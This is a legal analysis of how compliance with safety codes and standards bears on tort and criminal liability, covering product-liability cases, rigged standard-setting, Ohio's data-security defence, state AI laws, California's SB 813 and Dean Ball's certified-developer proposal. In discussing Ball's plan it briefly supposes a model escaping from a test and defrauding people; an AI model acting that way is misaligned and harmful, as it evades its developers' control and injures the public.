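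Complying with a private code occasionally wins a defendant the case before trial. Primerus cites *Norris v. Excel Industries*, a 2015 decision by a federal court in Virginia, as a case where compliance with an ANSI standard was enough for summary judgment (judgment without a trial). Virginia is favourable to such rulings because its highest court said in 1975 that following industry custom may be conclusive when there is no evidence that the product was not reasonably safe. Under that rule, compliance helps a defendant most when the plaintiff has little contrary evidence, for example because the judge has excluded the plaintiff's expert. A lawyer who cites *Norris* should therefore check what evidence the plaintiff had.

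### Judging the product instead of its maker

A manufacturer is strictly liable for the harm its defective products cause, however careful it was. In these cases, compliance with a code is harder to justify as evidence because the jury is not deciding whether anyone was careless.

Pennsylvania's highest court excluded evidence of industry standards in *Lewis v. Coffing Hoist* (1987), a case about an electric hoist whose control box had no guards around its buttons. The court thought such evidence would turn the jury's attention from the hoist itself to whether the company had acted reasonably in designing it.

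The same court returned to the question after the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed at a jobsite and Michael Sullivan fell through it. According to Marshall Dennehey's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Rules that Evidence of Product's Compliance with Governmental Regulations*, Sullivan argued that during normal use a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge did not let the manufacturer, Werner, present evidence that the scaffold met government and industry standards.

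Pennsylvania had changed its test for defects since *Lewis*. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the court overruled an older decision that had tried to keep negligence out of product cases, and let plaintiffs prove a defect by comparing a product's risks with the cost of reducing them. This risk-utility test resembles Hand's formula for negligence, so defendants had a good argument that industry standards had become relevant.

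Mundy (2023) rejected that argument in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, writing that *Tincher* "did not overrule *Lewis* or criticize its reasoning" and that strict liability remained separate from negligence (quoted in DLA Piper, 2024). According to the Bordas & Bordas summary, *Evidence of Compliance with Industry and Government Standards are Inadmissible in Pennsylvania*, evidence of compliance does not prove any characteristic of the product. It draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to whether a standards body would consider the product free of defects.

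Only three of the six justices joined that opinion. Donohue (2023) concurred in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, agreeing with the result on the record before the court. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence* reports that she thought the record inadequate to resolve the legal issue. Mundy's account of why *Lewis* survived *Tincher* is therefore not binding, though *Lewis* itself still is.

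Compliance with a standard can prove something about the product itself. If a standard requires a scaffold to hold four times its rated load, a scaffold that passes is strong, whatever its maker was thinking. But if nothing in the standard tests the pins, passing does not answer Sullivan's complaint. A judge could distinguish the two situations by asking which requirement the manufacturer relies on and whether it concerns the part that failed.

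California follows something closer to that approach. William Kim lost control of his Toyota Tundra pickup, drove off an embankment and suffered severe injuries. He and his wife claimed the truck was defective because vehicle stability control, which they said would have prevented the accident, was not standard equipment. The jury heard that no manufacturer at the time fitted it as standard on pickups, and found for Toyota.

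In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), the court held that the admissibility of Toyota's evidence of industry custom depended on what Toyota used it to prove. A manufacturer cannot use custom to show that it acted reasonably and so cannot be liable, since a product may have the same safety features as its competitors and still be defective (opinion excerpted in Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast*, 2018). But it may use custom to help show that its product was as safe as it should have been, given "the feasibility and cost of alternative designs", according to *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence in products liability* (2018) by Horvitz & Levy, a firm that had filed a brief in the case. The court upheld the verdict for Toyota.

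Under the risk-utility test used in Kim's case, once a California plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, and what a safer design would have cost. Other companies' practice would be evidence about the alternative design if they had tried stability control in pickups and found that it failed under heavy loads, but it would be very weak evidence about the truck if each had left it out because nobody else offered it.

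Yoka quotes one member of the court, who called the principle "unassailable, if a bit opaque". Jurors who hear that no other pickup had the system are supposed to use that fact to judge the truck, not to conclude that Toyota did what any reasonable company would, but many will do both. The California rule is still better than excluding the evidence, because a jury that hears only the plaintiff's estimate of what was feasible may overlook a real difficulty that the whole industry faced. A judge could reduce the risk of misuse by letting the jury hear that the industry left the feature out only after the manufacturer has explained why.

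California plaintiffs can also avoid such evidence by relying on the test of what ordinary consumers expect. A hotel guest who slipped in a bathtub sued its manufacturer, and his own expert agreed that the tub met industry standards. The appeals court still let the suit go ahead because this test depends on the general public's safety expectations, not on industry standards. Yoka, who represents plaintiffs, says that plaintiffs commonly plead negligence and then drop the claim before trial to keep out evidence of compliance. A plaintiff who brings up industry standards may lose that advantage, since the manufacturer can then respond with evidence that it complied.

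### Whether industries write weak codes

Philo argues that industries write undemanding codes, which, if true, would justify giving compliance little weight. Companies manipulated standard-setting in two antitrust cases, but they did not make a code too weak in either.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but Hydrolevel had begun selling a version with a time delay and had won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman and planned an enquiry to ASME about devices with a time delay.

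ASME's staff passed the enquiry to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a time delay could make a device unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. Most states had adopted the code, so the claim was very damaging. The Supreme Court held ASME liable under the antitrust laws because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

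The second case concerned the NFPA's National Electrical Code, which allowed steel conduit for electrical wiring. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the NFPA to approve its product too. A professional panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a majority vote at the annual meeting to pass. Steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders directed the recruits by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

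In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's defence that it had only been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, which the antitrust laws generally allow. The NFPA was a private body whose members had economic interests in the result, and no government had given it official authority. The steel companies did have a safety argument, that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a tall building, but they could have presented it without packing the meeting with supporters.

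Both schemes made a standard, or its official interpretation, less favourable to a competitor's product. A builder who had used plastic conduit, or a boiler owner with a Hydrolevel device, might have looked careless in court because of a commercial dispute. These cases therefore give at least as much reason to doubt that departing from a code shows negligence as to doubt that complying with it shows reasonable care.

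They also reveal little about the danger that worried Philo. A company that loses business because of a rigged vote knows about it and has a reason to sue. When all the manufacturers on a committee prefer a cheap requirement, none of them has lost anything, and the people who will get hurt do not know it yet. So the court record probably understates how often industries write weak codes.

Codes can also be stricter than ordinary practice, as the manuals in *Swaney* were. Yoka describes lawsuits over portable generators that lacked a sensor to shut them off when carbon monoxide built up. The manufacturers' own trade association had developed a standard with that feature through ANSI, and his firm used it against a manufacturer that wanted the case dismissed before trial. Disclosing committee records would have made Rosellini's rule fairer. After *Hydrolevel*, that disclosure should also cover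 any part a manufacturer played in interpreting the code.

### The argument for fixing a code's weight in advance

Codes deserve some deference because committee members may have worked with a machine for decades and know how operators misuse it, while jurors study one accident, already knowing that it happened. A manufacturer also sells the same machine in many states, where one jury may find its guard inadequate and another may find it excessive. Engineers cannot learn from such verdicts what to build, but they can at least consult a code before they start.

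A legislature can go further by enacting a safe harbour, a statutory defence or presumption for a defendant who followed a named code. Safe harbours appeal because they give companies a reason to follow the code. Suppose an unguarded machine causes $300 in injuries over its life, and its maker expects to pay for half of that because many victims never sue. The guard specified in the industry code costs $100 and halves the injuries. It saves the maker only $75 in liability, so he leaves it off. If compliance removed all his liability, the guard would save him $150, and he would fit it.

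The same safe harbour removes the maker's reason to do more than the code requires. Suppose that a $20 sensor, which is not in the code, would prevent another $60 in injuries on a guarded machine. Under ordinary liability the sensor saves the maker $30, so he adds it. Under the safe harbour it saves him nothing. Whether a safe harbour makes people safer therefore depends on how many companies would otherwise have ignored the code, and on how much worthwhile safety the code leaves out. The code is likely to leave out a lot where the technology changes faster than the committee can revise it.

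### Ohio's data-security defence

In 2018, Ohio passed a safe harbour that gives businesses an affirmative defence in data-breach cases. If hackers stole customers' bank details from an Ohio retailer and the customers sued it for negligence, the retailer could raise this defence but would have to prove it.

The retailer must first show that it had a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards for personal information. The programme must be designed to keep the information confidential, protect it against threats the retailer can anticipate, and prevent unauthorised access that is likely to lead to identity theft or fraud. Its scale must be appropriate to the retailer's size, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of security tools, so a corner shop does not need safeguards as extensive as a bank's.

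The programme must also reasonably conform to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Businesses subject to certain federal security laws, such as hospitals, can rely on those laws instead. A retailer that relies on the payment card industry's standard must combine it with another recognised framework. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

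The retailer must also have followed its programme. Written policies that nobody read would not be enough. If the retailer proves all of this, it defeats tort claims that poor security caused the breach, but not claims for breach of contract.

A business that never adopts a framework is no worse off under Ohio's statute than it was before. The legislature said that it was offering an incentive, not setting a minimum standard, so customers cannot treat the lack of a programme as a breach of the statute and still have to prove ordinary negligence.

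The defence may fail because NIST's framework helps an organisation decide which risks to deal with and does not prescribe a fixed set of controls. A customer's expert can therefore say that the retailer did not reasonably conform because it ignored an obvious weakness, and the trial may cover much the same ground as an ordinary negligence case. The retailer is still better off than without the framework, since the argument is about a document it could read beforehand. In 2021 Connecticut gave businesses that follow such frameworks a narrower protection. It covers only punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, so customers can still recover their losses.

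### The AI defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado have written NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into defences under their AI laws. NIST published the framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through means such as feedback from others or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Discovery through an internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a complete defence by itself,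 because the defendant must also have discovered the violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company had a defence if it found and cured a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent such as ISO 42001. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 amid pressure to replace it, so the 2024 wording may no longer be the law.

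Both states gave enforcement of these laws to the attorney general and denied a private right to sue under them, and neither defence was written for an injured person's negligence suit. A developer in an ordinary negligence case could still offer its compliance with NIST's framework, but only as evidence for the jury to weigh, and it would have to prove what compliance meant. Competent experts may disagree about whether a company has adequately managed a chatbot's risks, whereas an inspector can measure whether a ladder extends far enough above a roof.

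Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly in this way and doubt that courts will treat such new standards as safe harbours. A legislature can still require courts to treat them as safe harbours, and California considered doing so.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for a strong safe harbour. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, expected to qualify as a certifier.

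The committee's analysis objected that this would protect careless companies, including ones that had not built the system. In its example, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot recover damages from either the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards, and that a company with immunity would have a reason not to look for dangers in case it learned too much.

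McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The presumption would have been much weaker than its name suggests, because a plaintiff could have overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Since a plaintiff in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, the presumption would mostly have helped developers when the plaintiff had almost no such evidence.

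Later drafts dropped the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's January analysis, *SB 813* (2026), does not list it among the bill's provisions, although the section on costs still describes one. By July the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity, and pointed to established bodies that bring together thousands of specialists. The proposal for a commission was later dropped as well.

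Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. No one has to hire one of these auditors to develop or use AI in California.

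The Act contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption of due care. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Act also creates no liability solely for failing to comply with such a standard. California's rule is therefore nearly the same as the one New Mexico judges give to juries. It is also close to the position the Consumer Attorneys of California took in opposing the 2025 bill, which was that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good private standards.

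The sentence about audits leaves several questions open. It makes the fact of an audit relevant but does not mention the result, so a plaintiff could presumably use an audit that found a serious weakness. The audit report may still be hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the system was safe. The sentence also covers any action alleging that an AI system caused harm, which could include a strict liability claim based on consumers' expectations. California courts treat industry standards as irrelevant to such claims, and a developer might argue that SB 813 changes this for audits. It is also unclear what will count as a standard "identified" under the Act, because most of the agency's duties concern auditors' qualifications rather than the safety of AI models.

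SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no compliance defence of this kind.

### Ball's proposal for certified developers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, made a fuller case for a safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to an annual audit. In return, it would be protected from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

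Ball's plan offers narrower protection than the first version of SB 813. A developer would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, because no customer had misused the model. A developer would also lose protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The Senate committee's complaint that the bill would excuse everything except intentional misconduct therefore does not apply to Ball's plan, but its complaint about competing certifiers does.

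Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company over a swindler's calls, and making such a company pay for every misuse would hold it responsible for society's harms in general. He argues that foreseeability, which normally limits negligence liability, would not limit it here, because almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He also worries that jurors with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards by deciding cases about unusual accidents.

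The comparison with a phone company is weak where a developer can do more to prevent misuse. Ball's own list of tasks for frontier developers includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models' safeguards harder to bypass. A phone company does not ordinarily screen what its customers say. A developer that could easily have blocked a request for help with a cyberattack is much like the tug owner who could have bought a radio. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the plaintiff must still prove that the developer took too little care, and misuse of a well-protected model may not prove that.

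To deter lax certification, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke a certifier's licence if its poor oversight allows a major harm. Every developer it certified would then lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. But the penalty would also fall on developers that behaved well, and a commission may hesitate to expose much of an industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

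The proposal also does little for people injured by misuse. They could sue the misuser, who may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. Ball points out that only about half of the money in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but not for a safe harbour that leaves victims with no fund and no claim against the developer unless it was grossly negligent.

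He allows for weaker versions. In one, full protection would end at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, above which a developer would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. This would most help victims of the largest disasters. Another version would replace the safe harbour with a presumption for all tort claims, which would at least let people with smaller losses try to prove carelessness.

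Ball concedes that weaker protection might lead some developers to stay out. SB 813 gives them less reason to join than any of his versions, since a developer that pays for an audit gets only evidence, which may favour the plaintiff. The bill's auditors may depend for business on customers and insurers that require a report.

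## Safety codes in criminal prosecutions, 1942 to 2026

In a civil case, a court may presume that a company was careless if it broke a safety law, or careful if it followed a code. In a criminal trial, the United States Constitution does not let a judge tell jurors to presume carelessness from a violation. A prosecutor can still show them a safety code, but usually has to prove a much worse departure from ordinary care than a civil plaintiff does, and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

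### What a prosecutor has to prove

Criminal negligence is a gross departure from reasonable care, more than the carelessness that supports a civil claim. The best-known definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and criminally negligent if he should have noticed such a risk but did not. Either way, his conduct must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

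The word "gross" excludes most of the carelessness at issue in ordinary negligence suits. A tug owner who goes without a radio that is worth its cost is negligent under Hand's formula, but a jury could hardly call the omission gross if most careful owners had made the same mistake.

Two Supreme Court decisions in murder cases limit what judges may tell jurors to presume. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. Sandstrom admitted the killing but denied doing it purposely or knowingly. The Court overturned his conviction because jurors might have thought that they had to find intent, or that he had to disprove it. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), an escaped prisoner had shot a man through a front door and said that the gun went off by accident. The judge told jurors to presume intent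 but added that the defendant could rebut the presumption. The Court held, five to four, that this instruction was still unconstitutional because it relieved the state of proving an element of the crime. Judges may tell jurors that they are free to draw an inference, as long as it is reasonable.

Negligence per se therefore does not apply in criminal trials. California's civil rule presumes ordinary negligence from the breach of a safety law. A judge who told a manslaughter jury to presume criminal negligence in the same way would repeat the trial judge's error in *Francis*. The civil presumption would also be insufficient to prove criminal negligence, because it establishes only ordinary negligence.

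A legislature can avoid the problem by making the breach itself a crime. If a statute punishes anyone who locks a fire exit, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant locked it, with whatever knowledge or intent the statute requires. The jury does not have to presume carelessness, because carelessness is not an element of the offense. Many adopted fire codes work this way, usually with small penalties. Breaking a private code that no government has adopted is not itself a crime, but the code may be evidence that the defendant committed another crime.

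### Locked exits at the Cocoanut Grove

On November 28, 1942, a bar boy at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub, lit a match to find a light bulb in an artificial palm tree. The match apparently set the tree on fire, and the flames spread through the crowded club. Nearly 500 people died. One emergency door had a bar that should have opened it when pushed, but firemen found it locked with a key and broke it down with an axe. Two others were locked, and a clothing rack blocked a fourth. Rescuers found piles of bodies behind some of the doors.

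Barnett Welansky owned and ran the club but had been in the hospital for twelve days when the fire broke out. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to between twelve and fifteen years in prison. The prosecutor did not claim that Welansky had started the fire or meant to hurt anyone.

The safety rule in evidence was a set of plans for a new cocktail lounge, which Boston's building department had approved as a state law required. The plans called for an extra exit and for fire doors that would close automatically when heat melted their plugs. Welansky provided neither, although he planned to open the lounge the day after he fell ill.

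In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), Justice Lummus of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the trial judge had properly admitted the approved building plans and evidence of building law violations. A violation was not negligence per se in Massachusetts and could not by itself support a finding of reckless conduct, but the jury could consider it together with the locked doors. The plans were especially useful because they described this building and predated the fire, so they helped show that Welansky had left out precautions on purpose.

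Lummus wrote that Massachusetts common law had no crime of "criminal negligence" and required wanton or reckless conduct. But he also held that a man too heedless to realise a grave danger was reckless if an ordinary person would have realised it. The Model Penal Code would call that criminal negligence, so the two standards differ less than their wording suggests.

The prosecutor had also shown that the club's wiring was defective. Lummus said that a conviction could not rest on the wiring, because there was no evidence that Welansky knew or should have known about the defects, or that they contributed to the deaths. An electrical code might have proved that the wiring was defective, but not that Welansky knew about it or that anybody died because of it.

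### A dust warning at a chewing-gum factory

In February 1976, an insurer told Warner-Lambert that its chewing-gum factory in New York City was at risk of an explosion. Workers coated ropes of gum with magnesium stearate, a powdery lubricant. In bulk the powder only smoulders, but a thick enough cloud of it explodes if ignited. The insurer found that the concentration in the air was above the danger level. It recommended installing a dust extraction system and modifying the electrical equipment to meet the standards for dusty areas.

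Managers considered several proposals and decided to modify the machines so that they would not need the powder. By November they had modified one machine, and the factory was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day. Early on November 21, while workers were sweeping and blowing dust off a machine and the pipes above it, a small explosion set off a much larger one, and six workers died.

In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed an indictment charging the company and four of its managers and staff with manslaughter, which required recklessness, and criminally negligent homicide. Judge Jones accepted that there was enough evidence of a broad risk of explosion and that the defendants had been told about it. But nobody knew what had set off the first explosion. One theory was sparks from breaking machine parts, and another was that the liquid nitrogen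 used for cooling had produced liquid oxygen, which a moving part then ignited. Jones held that the evidence could not show that the defendants foresaw, or should have foreseen, the actual trigger.

The prosecutors argued that the defendants would have been liable no matter what had ignited the dust, even lightning. Jones replied that this was an expanded version of causation from civil law, and that a criminal conviction requires a more direct connection. He did not decide whether the managers' slow response to the warning was a gross departure from reasonable care.

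His decision is hard to reconcile with *Welansky*, in which Lummus said it was enough that the owner had recklessly disregarded his customers' safety "in the event of fire from any cause". The cases do differ, because blocked exits are dangerous in any fire, while the dust was harmless until something ignited it. But the insurer had recommended changes to the electrical equipment, presumably because sparks could foreseeably ignite dust. Lummus's approach also suits safety codes better. Committees require factories to remove dust because they cannot predict which spark will ignite it.

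New York judges later disagreed about how much certainty *Warner-Lambert* requires. In *People v. Roth*, another explosion case, the majority called the cause hypothetical and speculative. A dissenting judge pointed out that a fire investigator had been 99.9 per cent certain that the victim's high-pressure washer caused the explosion.

### Codes in the Station and *Rust* cases

On February 20, 2003, a fire destroyed the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, and killed 100 people. Daniel Biechele, a band's tour manager, had set off fireworks indoors, and they ignited foam that the owners, Michael and Jeffrey Derderian, had put on the walls to deaden sound.

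A grand jury charged Biechele and the two Derderian brothers with two kinds of involuntary manslaughter for every death. One kind required proof of criminal negligence, and the other, misdemeanour manslaughter, required proof that the defendant had committed a minor crime that led to the death. Biechele's minor crime was setting off fireworks without a permit, and the Derderians' was covering the walls with flammable material in breach of the state's fire code. In 2006 Biechele pleaded guilty to misdemeanour manslaughter and the brothers pleaded no contest to it. Biechele and Michael Derderian each had to serve up to four years in prison, while Jeffrey Derderian received a suspended sentence. Because there was no trial, no jury weighed the fire code as evidence.

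Misdemeanour manslaughter is the closest thing in criminal law to negligence per se. It avoids the rule in *Francis* because the minor crime is itself an element that the state must prove. But it can turn a small breach into a homicide because of an unlucky result, and the Model Penal Code leaves it out for that reason. The foam was a serious danger in itself. The lack of a permit is a weaker basis for a homicide charge, unless an official reviewing the application would probably have stopped the fireworks.

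Voluntary guidelines played a larger part in the prosecutions over the film *Rust*. On October 21, 2021, a revolver that the actor Alec Baldwin was holding fired a live round on a New Mexico film set, killing the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounding the director. A committee of film unions and producers publishes safety bulletins, which are not legally binding. The first bulletin, on firearms, prohibits bringing live ammunition onto a set and advises everyone to treat a gun as if it were loaded and to avoid pointing one at anybody.

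At the 2024 trial of the film's armourer, Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, prosecutors called an experienced armourer to explain the trade's safety practices. In New Mexico, involuntary manslaughter of this kind requires proof that the defendant should have known of the danger and acted with wilful disregard for other people's safety. The trade's rules helped prosecutors prove that she should have known of the danger, because any armourer should know why live rounds are banned. They still needed evidence of what she had done, including how she checked the ammunition. The jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the judge sentenced her to eighteen months in prison.

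The bulletins were less clearly useful against Baldwin. The actors' union said that checking guns is the armourer's job and that the industry's guidelines did not make performers responsible for it. Prosecutors could answer that the advice not to point a gun at people applies to whoever is holding it. The judge dismissed the case during Baldwin's trial in July 2024, before the jury could decide between these arguments, because the state had withheld evidence about ammunition.

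### A dump truck without a reversing alarm

Angelo Todesca Corporation, a Massachusetts paving company, was convicted of homicide partly because one of its trucks did not meet a rule in its own safety manual. The manual required every vehicle to have an alarm that sounds when it reverses. Around November 2000, Brian Gauthier noticed that the alarm on his dump truck was missing. The company's mechanics had no replacement in stock. Gauthier noted the missing alarm in his safety report every day and kept driving the truck.

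On December 1, Gauthier was delivering asphalt to a road-widening project in Centerville, where a police officer was directing traffic at the entrance to a shopping mall. Before his third delivery, the drivers agreed with the officer that Gauthier would reverse first, and one of them asked the officer to watch their backs. Nobody told the officer about the missing alarm. Gauthier turned off his radios, opened his window, checked his mirrors and backed up at walking pace. The officer walked into Gauthier's blind spot. Other drivers sounded their air horns, but neither man reacted in time. The truck, which weighed more than 79,000 pounds when fully loaded, pinned the officer's legs, and he died later that day.

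A jury acquitted Angelo Todesca Corporation of involuntary manslaughter but convicted it of motor vehicle homicide, and the judge fined it $2,500. The Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed the conviction for insufficient evidence in *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp* (2004), but the state's highest court restored it by four votes to three in *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006).

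The Massachusetts motor vehicle homicide statute is an exception to the usual requirement of gross carelessness. A driver commits the crime if their ordinary negligence on a public way endangers people and causes a death. The state must still prove negligence beyond a reasonable doubt, and the victim's own carelessness is not a defense unless it was the only cause of the death.

The company argued that a corporation cannot "operate" a vehicle. Justice Spina answered that corporations act only through people, so the company's argument would mean that no corporation could ever commit a crime. Under Massachusetts law, a prosecutor must prove that an individual committed a crime, that he was doing the company's business at the time, and that the company had authorized him to act for it in that business. The company apparently conceded the last two points, since delivering asphalt was Gauthier's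 job. Managers did not have to know about or approve his crime. Spina relied on an earlier case in which a company was guilty of selling alcohol to minors even though its policy strictly prohibited it.

The Model Penal Code is narrower, making a company guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

No state or federal law required an alarm on this kind of truck. An OSHA rule required either an alarm or an observer on some sites, but it did not apply to this site and was not in evidence. The company argued that driving without an alarm was therefore not a crime. Spina agreed, but said Gauthier's crime was careless driving and the manual was evidence of carelessness, as it would be in a Massachusetts civil case. He also relied on custom, because the company normally fitted alarms and the officer might have expected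 to hear one.

Causation was also in dispute. The officer had not reacted to the air horns or to the alarm on another truck that was reversing nearby. Spina thought the jury could reasonably find that an alarm on Gauthier's own truck would have sounded very close to the officer's ear, and that people recognise its beeping as a sign of a truck backing up.

Justice Cordy, dissenting, looked at how the company applied its rule. The mechanics had never heard of a truck being taken off the road for a missing alarm, and the company allowed drivers to use trucks that were waiting for other repairs. Gauthier had reported the problem and asked for a new alarm, as the company required. Cordy also doubted that the officer was relying on an alarm, since Gauthier had already made two deliveries that day without one.

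Cordy's argument is persuasive as a defence of Gauthier, but it makes the company look worse. Managers had weeks of written reports about the alarm, and drivers were not paid if their trucks did not run. The Massachusetts rule left little room to consider this, because the company's guilt depended on Gauthier's driving and not on how the company maintained its trucks. The Model Penal Code's test, based on what senior managers tolerated, would have been closer to the real complaint. The best evidence against Gauthier himself was unrelated to the manual, and it was that he sounded his horn while reversing on his first delivery but not on his last.

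Massachusetts judges still rely on the decision. In June 2026, *Commonwealth vs. Luis A. Carvalho* cited it for the principle that driving a defective vehicle can be negligent. The case involved a truck that travelled under highway overpasses with its dump body raised.

### Wilful violations of OSHA standards

Under section 666(e) of Title 29, an employer commits a federal crime if it wilfully violates an OSHA standard and the violation causes an employee's death. The prosecutor must also prove that the standard applied, but does not have to prove gross carelessness. Violating the general duty clause or an ANSI code that OSHA has not adopted is not enough, because neither is an OSHA standard.

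Wilfulness is often the hardest element to prove. In *United States v. Ladish Malting Co.* (1998), the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals overturned a conviction because the trial court had let the jury rely on what the company should have known. A consensus code can show that an industry understood a danger, but a prosecutor also needs evidence that the defendant did, such as a manager's copy of the code or a warning from an insurer.

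The penalties are light. A first offence carries at most six months in prison, although general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $500,000 for a company. The offence applies only to employers, and in 1991 the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary employee could not be guilty of helping his employer commit it.

State prosecutors have therefore sometimes charged employers with ordinary crimes. In *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire Corp.* (1989), Illinois had charged a company and several of its managers with aggravated battery and reckless conduct for exposing workers to toxic chemicals. The defendants argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Act displaced state criminal law on workplace conditions that OSHA regulates. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the prosecution to continue. It reasoned that Congress wanted to make workplaces safer, not to exempt employers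 from ordinary criminal law. New York's highest court reached the same conclusion in *People v. Pymm* (1990).

The employers' argument is strongest when they complied with OSHA's exposure limits. A state that prosecutes an employer for an exposure OSHA permits is in effect setting a stricter limit, which federal law generally forbids unless OSHA has approved the state's safety plan. This is a good reason to let jurors hear about an employer's compliance, but not to protect employers who ignored the federal rule. Jurors would rarely find that an employer who followed the rule had grossly departed from reasonable care.

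### The dust explosion at Didion Milling

On May 31, 2017, a dust explosion at Didion Milling's corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, killed five employees. The federal indictment in *United States of America v. Didion Milling, Inc* (2022) charged the company with two violations of section 666(e), both based on OSHA's grain-handling standard.

The first concerned cleaning. OSHA required a written programme stating the frequency and methods "determined best" to reduce loose grain dust. Didion had no programme specifically for preventing explosions and relied on a food-safety schedule, under which workers generally cleaned dust from floors, walls and equipment once a week to keep out insects. The indictment alleged that managers knew this was inadequate, because dust built up faster in some areas and workers could not safely reach some overhead surfaces while the mill was running. It also alleged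 that managers knew workers often missed the weekly cleanings.

The second charge involved a more specific rule, which requires a device that collects dust inside a mill to have either a vent that directs an explosion outdoors or a system to suppress it. The indictment alleged that at least two dozen of Didion's indoor collectors had neither, and that the explosion had burst out of one of them.

Didion's own rules were central to the charges. The missed cleanings were evidence that the company did less than it had planned in its cleaning schedule. Workers were supposed to initial a logbook after each cleaning, and company policy prohibited backdating. According to the indictment, employees forged initials and backdated entries, then carried out special cleanings before food-safety auditors arrived.

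Didion Milling pleaded guilty to falsifying records, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Didion Milling, Inc., et al.* No jury decided whether the company had wilfully broken the grain-handling standard. In January 2024 a judge fined the company $1 million, put it on probation for five years and ordered it to pay $10.25 million in restitution.

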